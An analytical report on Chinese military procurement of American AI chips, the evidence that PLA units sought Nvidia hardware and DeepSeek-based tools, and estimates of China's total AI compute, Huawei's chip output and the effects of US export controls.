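CSET found 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 with a listed price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, which would buy four to ten leading AI chips at Allen's price of $25,000 to $60,000 each. The number of awards rose 20 per cent (CSET reports 16), from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. The PLA may have bought more or simply published more notices.

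### American chips in the records

The earliest of the chip studies is CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022). CSET searched 66,000 purchase records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020, and found 24 contracts for AI chips. It could identify 97 individual chips, nearly all designed by American companies such as Nvidia, Intel and Xilinx. It found no orders for high-end AI chips from Chinese designers such as Huawei.

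The total of 97 is probably too low, because only 11 of the contracts gave a quantity. It also covers a mix of products, including chips with reconfigurable circuits, and some of these are far less powerful than Nvidia's best chips.

CSET judged that probably none of the 97 chips had needed an export licence, and none of the seven suppliers it identified was on a US list of restricted buyers. The study is therefore evidence of legal trade. It gave advocates of country-wide controls a good argument, although CSET warned against a chip embargo and proposed limits based on the chips' technical features.

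WireScreen published a much larger study in June 2026. Its author, John Costello, a former White House cyber official, examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records from 2019 to 2025. According to WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), over 540 of the records name an AI chip by model, and the buyers come from every major branch of the PLA. The announcement gives figures for four Nvidia chips:

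| Chip | Records that name it | US controls on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | since October 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | since October 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | since October 2022 |
| H800 | 17 | since October 2023 |

The A100 figure is the largest but the hardest to interpret, because Nvidia launched the chip in 2020 and most Chinese customers could buy it legally for about two years. The 70 records for the A800, a version that Nvidia designed to comply with the first rules, date from the year or so when it could be legally sold in China. The 58 H100 records are better evidence of demand for banned chips, because the US government restricted the H100 before it was widely on sale.

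### Orders and deliveries

The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) explains that the records document suppliers' agreements to deliver these chips, but not the final delivery. The records therefore support a weaker claim than WireScreen's title, which states that the PLA "has been acquiring" the chips. Costello told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military, but a signed contract can't establish that.

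After the controls of 2022 and 2023, the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, part of the PLA's Cyberspace Force, issued tenders for American chips that failed, and had to advertise again in a different form. A purchase that fails once and succeeds later can leave two notices, so tighter controls can increase the number of notices. WireScreen counted 374 companies in the supply network, from large listed firms to shell companies with one employee. Costello estimates that the PLA took about a year to adapt to the controls.

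The Wire China, a news magazine, compared Nvidia's public list of more than 120 Chinese partners with procurement records. At least 23 of the partners had won contracts since 2022 from buyers on the Entity List, subsidiaries of sanctioned defence groups, or customers whose names were hidden in the records. The average contract was worth about $250,000. The records do not show that every contract included Nvidia products, and one partner said its three contracts with military or unnamed buyers included no Nvidia products. Nvidia replied that companies can join its partner network without receiving products from Nvidia.

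Patent applications and research papers are better evidence that chips were delivered, because they often name the hardware used to train a model. In a review carried by the Taipei Times (2025), Reuters found 35 patent applications from the previous two years that mentioned A100s. The applicants were the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and the "Seven Sons", a group of universities with a history of defence research. In June 2025 a PLA Rocket Force university applied for a patent on a system for detecting targets in remote-sensing data, and stated that it had used A100s to train the model.

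An applicant has little reason to invent the use of A100s, so PLA institutions have almost certainly used them. But Reuters could not establish whether they had obtained the chips before the ban, and an A100 from 2021 would still work in 2025.

### Small orders, mostly for research

In May 2025, a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s. According to McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (CSET, April 2026), the laboratory planned to use them to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, which probably means how objects appear to radar and heat sensors. It would do this with two published language models, DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B.

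The models' names allow a rough check on how many chips the laboratory needed. A model with 70 billion weights stored as 16-bit numbers takes up 140 gigabytes, so two H100s with 80 gigabytes each can hold it. Sixteen H100s could run eight copies or adapt the model to the laboratory's own data, but they would be far too few to train a leading general model from scratch.

McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of RFPs from 2023 to 2026 for advanced American-designed AI hardware, some of it controlled. In July 2025, one buyer asked for a server with H20s to run simulations. A year earlier, a PLA unit had sought 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100s or A100s. A core hour is one processor core working for one hour, so a machine with 10,000 cores would take about six weeks to provide that many. The figure presumably refers to ordinary processor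 cores, in which case it does not measure the time the unit wanted on Nvidia's chips.

The PLA can also rent chips inside China. WireScreen found that the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force had agreed to buy up to about $2.8 million of chip time from a Chinese computing company. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, the full amount would rent about 160 chips continuously for a year.

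Universities' orders are also small. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that military-linked universities had been seeking H200s for a year, often asking for a single server with eight chips. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* counted at least 56 restricted American chips, worth $1.7 million, that universities and research institutes procured between July 2025 and mid-January 2026.

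The C4ADS study is weak evidence of military use. Its examples include a medical AI platform at Peking University, face recognition for a "smart classroom", and remote control of a container terminal at Shanghai Maritime University, which had not yet awarded its contract. C4ADS writes that the buyers' academic status obscured their ties to intelligence and military bodies. The tie it cites for Shanghai Maritime University is that the university has supplied a design institute owned by a state shipbuilder. Such a university may well help the navy, but its container terminal project may still be civilian.

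It is often unclear whether the buyer is military or civilian, even at universities with much closer ties to the armed forces. The Wire China gives the share of employed graduates who went to defence contractors in 2019 for six of the Seven Sons, and the highest was 26 per cent, at Northwestern Polytechnical University. A server bought there could be used in a missile laboratory or for a student's thesis on traffic.

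In the largest contract in WireScreen's study, the National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the Entity List since 2015, awarded about $55 million for a computing cluster with 474 nodes, or linked servers. At Allen's prices, that sum would buy between 900 and 2,200 leading AI chips if the university spent all of it on them. The cluster may contain far fewer, because many of the nodes may have only ordinary processors.

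Some buyers are operational units. In January 2024, a Cyberspace Force unit in Beijing asked for four servers with A100s and required that they run hashcat, a password-cracking program. Password cracking, like other trial-and-error codebreaking, is easy to divide among chips, so a larger number of slower chips could also do it.

The PLA's AI purchases as a whole also look experimental. Probasco and colleagues studied more than 9,000 RFPs from 2023 and 2024 and found that most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. None was for a major weapons system, and the researchers could not tell whether the PLA had adopted anything the projects produced.

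Probasco and colleagues nevertheless advise against relaxing chip controls. They mention the evidence for this advice but barely describe it, because they had largely set aside the notices about semiconductors for a later study. McFaul and Bresnick published some of the missing examples in an article two months later.

### Models that civilians train

A PLA unit can also benefit from American chips indirectly, by running a published model that a Chinese company trained on them. Epoch AI, in research cited by The Wire China, looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had used Western hardware to train more than 90 per cent of them.

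McFaul and Bresnick found requests for proposals involving models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and other Chinese companies. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training range that would work with DeepSeek and other large models, and listed "intelligent attack" among the functions. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate documents, answer questions, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another buyer wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. Cheung and Lau found dozens of notices over six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek, and Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

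McFaul and Bresnick conclude that slowing China's leading AI companies will also slow the PLA. The notices support the first step of this argument by showing that the PLA clearly wants commercial models. But the conclusion also assumes that the PLA will perform its tasks less well if the models improve more slowly. An older model can already translate a document well enough. An attack on a defended network probably benefits much more from a better model, so the argument is stronger for cyber operations than for office work. Controls on future chips also cannot take back a model that a company has already published.

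The laboratory requested DeepSeek-70B, which is probably the model that DeepSeek made in January 2025 by training Meta's Llama on answers from its own larger model, R1. If so, the laboratory wanted to use its H100s to run a Chinese adaptation of an American model. Limits on chip sales to China could not have prevented Meta from training the original in the United States and publishing it.

PLA researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Cheung and Lau cite researchers at the National University of Defense Technology who say it needs less computing power and works on Huawei's less advanced chips. Others warn that R1 is too large for small unmanned vehicles, that DeepSeek's models sometimes assign targets too aggressively, and that the tests have used small samples.

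Researchers at Xi'an Technological University say that their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and the speed is of little use unless the assessments are right. Published results like these are good evidence that Chinese military researchers are interested in language models, but not that commanders can depend on them.

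### "They simply can't rely on it"

On CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* in July 2025, Jensen Huang of Nvidia dismissed the worry that the PLA would use American chips. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's Huang Says China's Military Unlikely to Use US AI Chips* (2025) quotes him as saying, "They simply can't rely on it." According to TechSpot, he said that the supply "could be limited at any time" and that China already has plenty of computing capacity.

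James Mulvenon, a PLA specialist at Pamir Consulting, answered this argument before a Senate subcommittee that December. He testified that industry leaders are wrong to say that the PLA does not need American chips or that it cannot rely on them (Mulvenon, 2025). By his account, the PLA is building its whole command system around AI, which requires vast amounts of compute. He said that the PLA already designs American technology into its systems, mainly because it performs better and uses less power than the Chinese equivalents.

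Huang is predicting what a prudent army would do. He is wrong about demand, because PLA units kept requesting Nvidia chips for years after Washington had shown that it would cut off the supply. He may still be right about equipment that has to work in a war. A laboratory that loses its supply can finish its experiment with the chips it has, but a command system needs spare parts and replacements for many years.

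Mulvenon's claim that the PLA builds American technology into its systems goes further than the procurement studies, which mostly describe servers, research and trials. He also argues that widespread smuggling undercuts the idea that the PLA lacks steady access to the most advanced chips in production quantities, but smuggling is evidence only that the chips reach China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips amount to the equivalent of 660,000 H100s. The military orders that researchers have found are far smaller, from tens of chips to a few thousand at most. Most of the smuggled chips probably went to companies.

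Nvidia's later replies focused on the number of chips. Its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on networks of 100,000 chips or more, and called the idea that the PLA relied on a small number of Nvidia's chips "silly". The company made a similar argument to The Wire China about "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" (graphics processing units, the type of chip it sells for AI).

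A network of 100,000 chips is a reasonable benchmark for training a leading model, but no PLA unit seems to have tried to train one by itself. A laboratory that wants to adapt a published model may need only sixteen chips, so the benchmark is wrong for that work. The figure of "a few dozen" is also hard to reconcile with more than 540 records, unless nearly all of the purchases failed.

The patent applications suggest that university researchers can use restricted chips without Nvidia's help. Rizzo had earlier told Reuters that such chips would be a "nonstarter" for military applications without support, software or maintenance, which may be true of a system in combat.

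Nvidia's best argument is that China has its own chips. Rizzo says that it has more than enough for all its military applications, "with millions to spare". If he is right, PLA units probably still ask for Nvidia's products because their researchers already know how to program them. That would make Nvidia's chips a preference rather than a need, but a control that forces a laboratory to use unfamiliar chips still slows its work. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at the National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree". An officer in his position has reason to play down the damage, so the admission deserves some weight.

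### The move to Huawei

Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation analysed several hundred PLA tenders from six months of 2025. Cheung told Reuters that the PLA was making more use of contractors that claim to use only Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's AI chips. Reuters also found military demand for Huawei chips, but could not confirm that this demand had grown.

One of these contractors is Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company in a coal-mining region that has won some of the largest PLA contracts for DeepSeek systems. Cheung and Lau report that it builds its computers mainly around Huawei's Kunpeng and Ascend processors and advertises the Chinese origin of its core components. Such claims are not always reliable. In February 2026 the PLA banned 100 Trust from military procurement for a year for submitting false bidding materials. WireScreen also found that military buyers often sought Chinese-branded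 servers containing Nvidia chips, so the word "domestic" in a tender does not prove that the chips are Chinese.

Even so, the shift is probably real. CSET found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips in the records from 2020, but by 2025 both Jamestown and Reuters had found demand for Huawei's. McFaul and Bresnick also note that many of the RFPs in their collection require domestic technology.

University researchers have been slower to change. Over two years, the Seven Sons and the National University of Defense Technology filed 35 patent applications that mention Nvidia's A100 and 15 that mention Huawei's Ascend. Patent applications describe work that began months or years earlier, so a change in purchasing would appear in them late. By contrast, Landship Information Technology, which fits AI systems to military vehicles, advertises software that runs on Huawei chips and finds targets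 in satellite images. This roughly fits Huang's argument, which implies that laboratories would use Nvidia chips and systems in the field would use Huawei's, but the evidence is only a few dozen patent applications and some marketing.

The move to Huawei can support either side of the argument over export controls. If Huawei's chips are now good enough for military work, withholding Nvidia's achieves little. If the PLA is accepting worse chips because Beijing insists on them or Washington blocks the alternative, its systems may be slower or use more power than they otherwise would. Analysts would need to compare how the same military software performs on both kinds of chip to tell which is the case.

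### What the public notices leave out

All of these studies depend on unclassified notices. The PLA also awards secret contracts, including nearly 2,000 between March and December 2020, and any of those could have involved AI chips. C4ADS (2026), in the fuller version of its study, says its findings almost certainly understate the volume of diverted chips. That conclusion is safe, but the public notices don't necessarily understate how much the PLA depends on American chips. The most sensitive systems may have to use Chinese hardware, in which case the notices would make the PLA look more dependent on Nvidia than it is. Secrecy could also hide the most embarrassing purchases of banned chips, which would make the PLA look less dependent than it is.

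Public notices probably exaggerate the role of new commercial suppliers. McFaul and colleagues examined 338 organisations that had each won at least two AI-related contracts, and nearly three-quarters were companies that declared no state ownership. But according to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA publishes requests for proposals especially to attract companies that have not worked with it before. A sample of these notices will therefore include many such companies, while the established defence groups may do more of their work under unpublished contracts.

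Other researchers also can't easily check a translation or find out whether a buyer later cancelled an order. Probasco and colleagues quote from individual RFPs but leave out the references, because the documents are sensitive and no longer online, and they invite readers to contact them about sources. C4ADS keeps its procurement documents and offers them on request.

Several teams found the same kinds of request, which is somewhat reassuring, but they may have counted many of the same notices. The US-China commission's November 2026 report cites records from the same years as WireScreen's study and nearly the same list of chips, so it is probably not independent confirmation.

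The disappearance of old notices also makes future trends harder to judge. If fewer notices name Nvidia chips in 2027, the PLA may no longer want them, or it may be concealing its requests because American analysts read its tenders.

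## Estimates of China's computing power and of what the controls have changed

Procurement notices show what individual PLA units tried to buy, but the case for country-wide controls concerns the much larger total compute available to all of China's companies, universities and state bodies. A detailed public estimate from early 2026 put this total at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

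### Counting a country's chips

Analysts convert chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Like TPP, this unit undervalues the H20 for running trained models.

The figure of 2.8 million comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in which the analyst Aqib Zakaria added up four sources of compute:

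| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

The estimate of legal purchases is the most certain, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high ones. The total would reach either end only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction, so the true range is narrower if their errors are unrelated. However, the count includes chips that have since failed, and it is based on the speeds Chinese manufacturers advertise, with no adjustment for overstatement.

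In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino worked backwards from the computing that Chinese models need for training and serving users, and also estimated about 2.8 million. The two analysts compared results only after they had finished, which is mildly reassuring. But Corvino calls his method the less precise one, so the closeness of the two estimates is probably luck.

According to a Chinese government speech cited in a reader's comment under Zakaria's article, China had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals the computing power of about 1.6 million H100s. Zakaria's three sources inside China add up to 1.8 million.

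Estimates of China's share of the world's compute depend on what analysts count. Zakaria's total is about 14 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled and rented chips. Both numbers can be right, so people on either side of the argument can cite the one that supports their case.

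### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI based its estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents on two separate calculations. One starts from indictments and press investigations, which describe diverted or missing chips equal to nearly 300,000 H100s, most of them in the cases of Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. The researchers assumed that investigators find about a quarter of all smuggling, a rate they took partly from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. After allowing for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, they arrived at 530,000.

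The other calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, which gives an estimate of 700,000 chips. Reporters found dozens of dealers in 2024, but the volume per dealer could be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

Neither method can measure how much smuggling goes undetected. If investigators find 80 per cent of smuggled chips, 300,000 known chips imply a total of 375,000, but if they find only 10 per cent, the total is 3 million. A single case can also shift the result, as when news of the Supermicro charges raised Zakaria's estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. The published estimates are not independent either, because Zakaria started from an earlier figure by the Center for a New American Security, and Epoch AI used part of that centre's method.

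Customs records offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have little reason to deceive Chinese customs officers, because selling export-controlled chips is legal in China. The sixfold difference is hard to explain by the innocent reasons that customs figures often disagree, such as goods passing through a third port.

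Rented compute is the largest and least certain item in Zakaria's count. Zakaria listed known data centres abroad that serve Chinese customers and added an allowance for undiscovered ones. All four major American cloud companies declined to say how much of their compute Chinese firms use.

Chinese developers can probably train large models on rented chips abroad, though Zakaria doubts it because of the delay in sending data to and from China. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre, and the Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. It also describes a $1.2 billion deal that gives Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Japan. Each B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the deal provides about 50 times the limit in BIS's November 2026 rule on rented compute.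 Zakaria's estimate predates that rule, which may reduce the amount of rented compute.

### McGuire's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia

The stock of chips in China includes many that Washington would like to cut off. To judge how well China could manage without them, analysts estimate what its own companies add each year. Chris McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, compared Huawei with Nvidia by multiplying the number of chips each company makes by their TPP. McGuire had earlier helped design the American chip controls as a national security official. The comparison uses these assumptions:

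| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the median case Huawei's share starts below 3 per cent and falls to 1 per cent by 2027. It falls even though Huawei makes five times as many chips, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. McGuire calculated that the best American chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in 2025, and would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027.

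Huawei made more chips in 2025 than McGuire expected. McGuire described the high case of 800,000 as double the highest public estimates, but Epoch AI now gives 800,000 as its central estimate for that year. Market data give a roughly similar figure. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips, and the research firm IDC attributes about half of Chinese sales to Huawei, which would be about 825,000 chips.

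Huawei has also moved its timetable forward. McGuire relied on a roadmap in which the Ascend 960, due at the end of 2027, would be Huawei's first chip to beat the H200. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that one version is now due in the first quarter of 2027 and another in the third. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) notes that this brings the training version forward by nine months, but that Huawei admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand. The 960 should be about twice as fast as the 950, which McGuire assumed for 2027. Even if every chip Huawei made that year were a 960, Huawei's share in the high case would rise only from 2 to about 4 per cent.

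Epoch AI estimates 2026 output at 1.5 million chips for Huawei, halfway between McGuire's two cases, and 5.9 million for Nvidia. In H100-equivalents, that is 880,000 and 23 million, which puts Huawei at just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's total, or at most 6 per cent given the uncertainty. McGuire's median case for Huawei's 2025 output was about half the later estimate, but this barely affects the conclusion, because Nvidia makes about four times as many chips and each is on average more than six times as powerful.

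Other estimates are lower. Feith gave senators an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that put Huawei's 2026 output at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents. The B300 is one of Nvidia's newest chips and is equivalent to about 3.5 H100s. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei is about 250,000 B300-equivalents. The two organizations' estimates of American output are nearly the same, so they disagree mostly about Huawei.

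All these figures measure arithmetic, and Huawei does better on memory speed. Epoch AI expects that with only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's in arithmetic but 3.2 per cent in memory speed. Nvidia's lead is probably larger in practice than in the specifications. Huawei's Ascend 910C is specified at about 80 per cent of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it delivers only 60 per cent of the H100's performance.

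### How Chinese are Chinese chips?

Some chips that analysts count as Chinese depended on foreign factories. An AI chip contains one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. McGuire reports that TSMC made nearly 3 million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of American controls. Zakaria's count includes about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs, with one die each, and 650,000 910Cs, with two. Those chips needed about 1.9 million dies, all of which TSMC could have made.

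China's capacity to replace those dies limits its chip output less than its supply of high-bandwidth memory does. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could in principle make tens of millions of dies a year if it made nothing else on its advanced lines. But the firm expected only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, because Huawei lacked high-bandwidth memory.

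Epoch AI also considers memory the main limit. It estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and the rest will use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. In testimony to the House Select Committee on China, Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution instead identified advanced factory capacity as China's main bottleneck.

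If memory limits China's chip production, the December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory have most of the effect, and they will have less as Chinese memory makers expand. If factories are the limit, controls on chipmaking machines matter more. Memory seems the more likely limit, because a shortage would explain why Huawei put slower memory into half of its chips.

### The official estimates

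American officials have given very different figures for Huawei's output. In June 2025 BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). He also warned against a "false sense of security". Six months later, when President Trump approved sales of the H200, White House officials had reportedly concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Tom's Hardware contrasts this with other reports of a plan to make 600,000.

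Nvidia had given the government a report of its own. In it, Nvidia put Huawei's 2025 sales at 1 million chips and warned that they would "soar" if Nvidia stayed shut out of China, according to The Wire China, which reviewed the report. Nvidia took its numbers from outside researchers and banks, and did not mention that Huawei's chips are slower.

| Estimate | Year | Huawei AI chips |
|---|---|---|
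| Kessler, BIS | 2025 | 200,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 2025 | 200,000 to 300,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 |
| Nvidia's report | 2025 | 1 million |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million |
| White House, as reported | 2026 | a few million, 910Cs only |

Each official figure supported the policy of the time. Kessler was defending controls that Congress feared were failing, and the White House was explaining why it had relaxed them. Nvidia's figure for 2025 was closer to later estimates than Kessler's was, although Nvidia had an obvious interest in a high figure. Even Nvidia's own numbers don't support its conclusion that Huawei could satisfy world demand.

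John Moolenaar (2025), the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, objected to the "few million" estimate. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which matches Nvidia's NVL72, had impressed White House officials. Moolenaar pointed out that it uses more than five times as many chips to do so, and that investigators had found Taiwanese and South Korean parts inside the 910C. The estimate now looks much too high, since Epoch AI expects about 430,000 new 910Cs in 2026, all using stockpiled or smuggled memory.

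In June 2026 a member of Congress proposed an amendment, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), that would require the Commerce Department to assess China's leading AI chips every year. Congress may therefore soon get regular figures on them.

### The gap that denial might create

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, January 2026) compares the best chip an American can buy with the best one Nvidia may sell to China, using data on 102 Nvidia chips released since the mid-2000s. Under the rules before the H200 decision, China's best legal option was the H20. The B300, the best chip available to Americans, has 23.6 times the H20's total processing performance (TPP). Allowing the H200 reduces that ratio to 3.54.

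The gap is smaller per dollar. A B300 offers 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as an H20, and 2.57 times as much as an H200. A Chinese company that bought H200s would therefore pay about two and a half times as much as a B300 buyer for the same TPP, a serious cost but one that a state could subsidise.

The 3.54-fold gap also applies to only one point in time. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips doubles every 1.43 years. If their TPP grew at that rate and the H200 remained the best legal chip, the gap would grow to about 9-fold after two years.

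Both gaps would hold only if the controls worked and nobody else offered China a comparable chip. But smugglers have brought in B200s, and Huawei's 910C has about five times the TPP of an H20, so the practical gap was never as large as 23.6. The study also casts doubt on whether such gaps last, citing Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery, which failed to keep the technology from the United States and continental Europe. But textile machines are much easier to copy than the equipment in a modern chip factory, so the example is weak evidence of how long this gap will last.

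### The missing counterfactual

The estimates so far describe how much computing power China has. The effect of the controls is the difference between that amount and what China would have had without them. The US-China commission's finding that controls largely explain the compute gap depends on this counterfactual, which nobody can observe.

McGuire's figures allow a rough estimate of what China would have bought in 2025 without the controls. They imply that Nvidia made about 12 million H100-equivalents that year. Before the controls, China provided 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. At that share, it would have bought 2.4 to 3 million H100-equivalents in 2025, about as many as Zakaria's whole count. But American cloud companies now invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. If purchases had been proportional to investment, China would have bought an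 eighth of Nvidia's output, or 1.5 million.

Both results are well above what China seems to have obtained in 2025, so the controls very probably reduced its compute. The size of the reduction is uncertain by a factor of two or more, not counting the uncertainty about how many American chips Beijing would have let in.

Events in 2026 showed how much Beijing's choices matter. McGuire calculated that importing 3 million H200s that year would give China more compute than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029. But Kessler testified in July that there had been "very few shipments", according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had said within days of the decision that China was rejecting the chips. McGuire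 had called China's earlier refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. That explanation looks weaker now that Beijing has also kept out most of the better chips, though it may be holding out for Blackwells.

Models of future policy have the same problem. The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if it banned all exports and nobody smuggled chips. It estimated a far smaller advantage if the United States sold China a cut-down Blackwell chip. The no-smuggling assumption provides a useful benchmark, but no government has a policy that would eliminate smuggling.

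### Whether Chinese laboratories are short of chips or money

There is strong evidence that Chinese AI developers want more compute than they can get. Chan testified in April 2026 that limited access to compute constrains Chinese laboratories, particularly start-ups. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reaches the same conclusion after visits to several leading companies that spring, and cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* reports that developers have also been looking for ways to rent Nvidia's newest chips.

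The cause of the shortage is less clear. Chan blames both export controls and a lack of capital. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. If money is the problem, Chinese companies would have bought far fewer chips than American ones even without export controls. McGuire argues the reverse, that Chinese companies invest little because they can't get enough chips to fill a large data centre.

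Chinese companies' spending when they could buy chips gives McGuire some support. They spent almost $18 billion on H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and its restriction in April 2025, and would presumably have spent more on a full-strength chip. But $18 billion is far less than the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026, so capital must explain part of the difference.

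The chip shortage has affected Chinese models surprisingly little. Chan puts them several months or more behind American ones, even though Huawei produces less than a twentieth as much computing power as Nvidia. Chinese laboratories get more out of their chips by building models that use only some of their weights for each word, storing the weights with fewer bits, and training on the answers of better American models. They also have smuggled and rented chips, which estimates of Huawei's output leave out. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that AI has outgrown a policy based on hardware. That conclusion is too strong while laboratories still complain so much about hardware, but Chinese models are clearly closer to American ones than the gap in chips would suggest.

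### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

A common objection is that the controls gave China's chip companies the customers they lacked. Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before 2023. Chan cites IDC's figure that Chinese companies had 41 per cent by 2025. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, from Tom's Hardware, reports a forecast that they will soon have nearly all of the market.

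Domestic chipmakers' market share is poor evidence that their production is growing faster, because it also rises when imports fall. Suppose a country makes 100 chips and imports 900. If a ban cuts imports to 150, the domestic share rises from 10 to 40 per cent even though domestic production has not changed. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that China's chip development correlates with tighter American controls, but the AI boom also contributed to both.

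China has tried to build a chip industry for decades and set ambitious targets in 2014. Chan argues that two rounds of American controls then made self-sufficiency a priority for the whole state. The first stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips and kept the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and the second was the chip rules of 2022 and 2023. Chan concludes that controls slow China's AI in the near term but "may ultimately accelerate China's chip development efforts".

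This effect is easiest to see in software. Subsidies can pay for a factory, but they cannot easily get Alibaba's engineers to spend months finding faults in Huawei's programming tools while better ones are on sale. Once Nvidia's chips became scarce, the engineers had a reason to do it. Epoch AI describes a possible cycle in which Huawei improves its software and chips in response to developers' complaints, which then attracts more developers. It considers the cycle real but still at an early stage.

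*The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a 2024 CSIS series, distinguishes between designing out an American product, by replacing it with a similar one from elsewhere, and designing around it, by finding a technology that makes it unnecessary. Huawei has done both with memory. One version of its 950 chip uses Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and the other uses none. The second version has only half the 910C's memory speed, which gives an idea of how much the workaround reduces performance.

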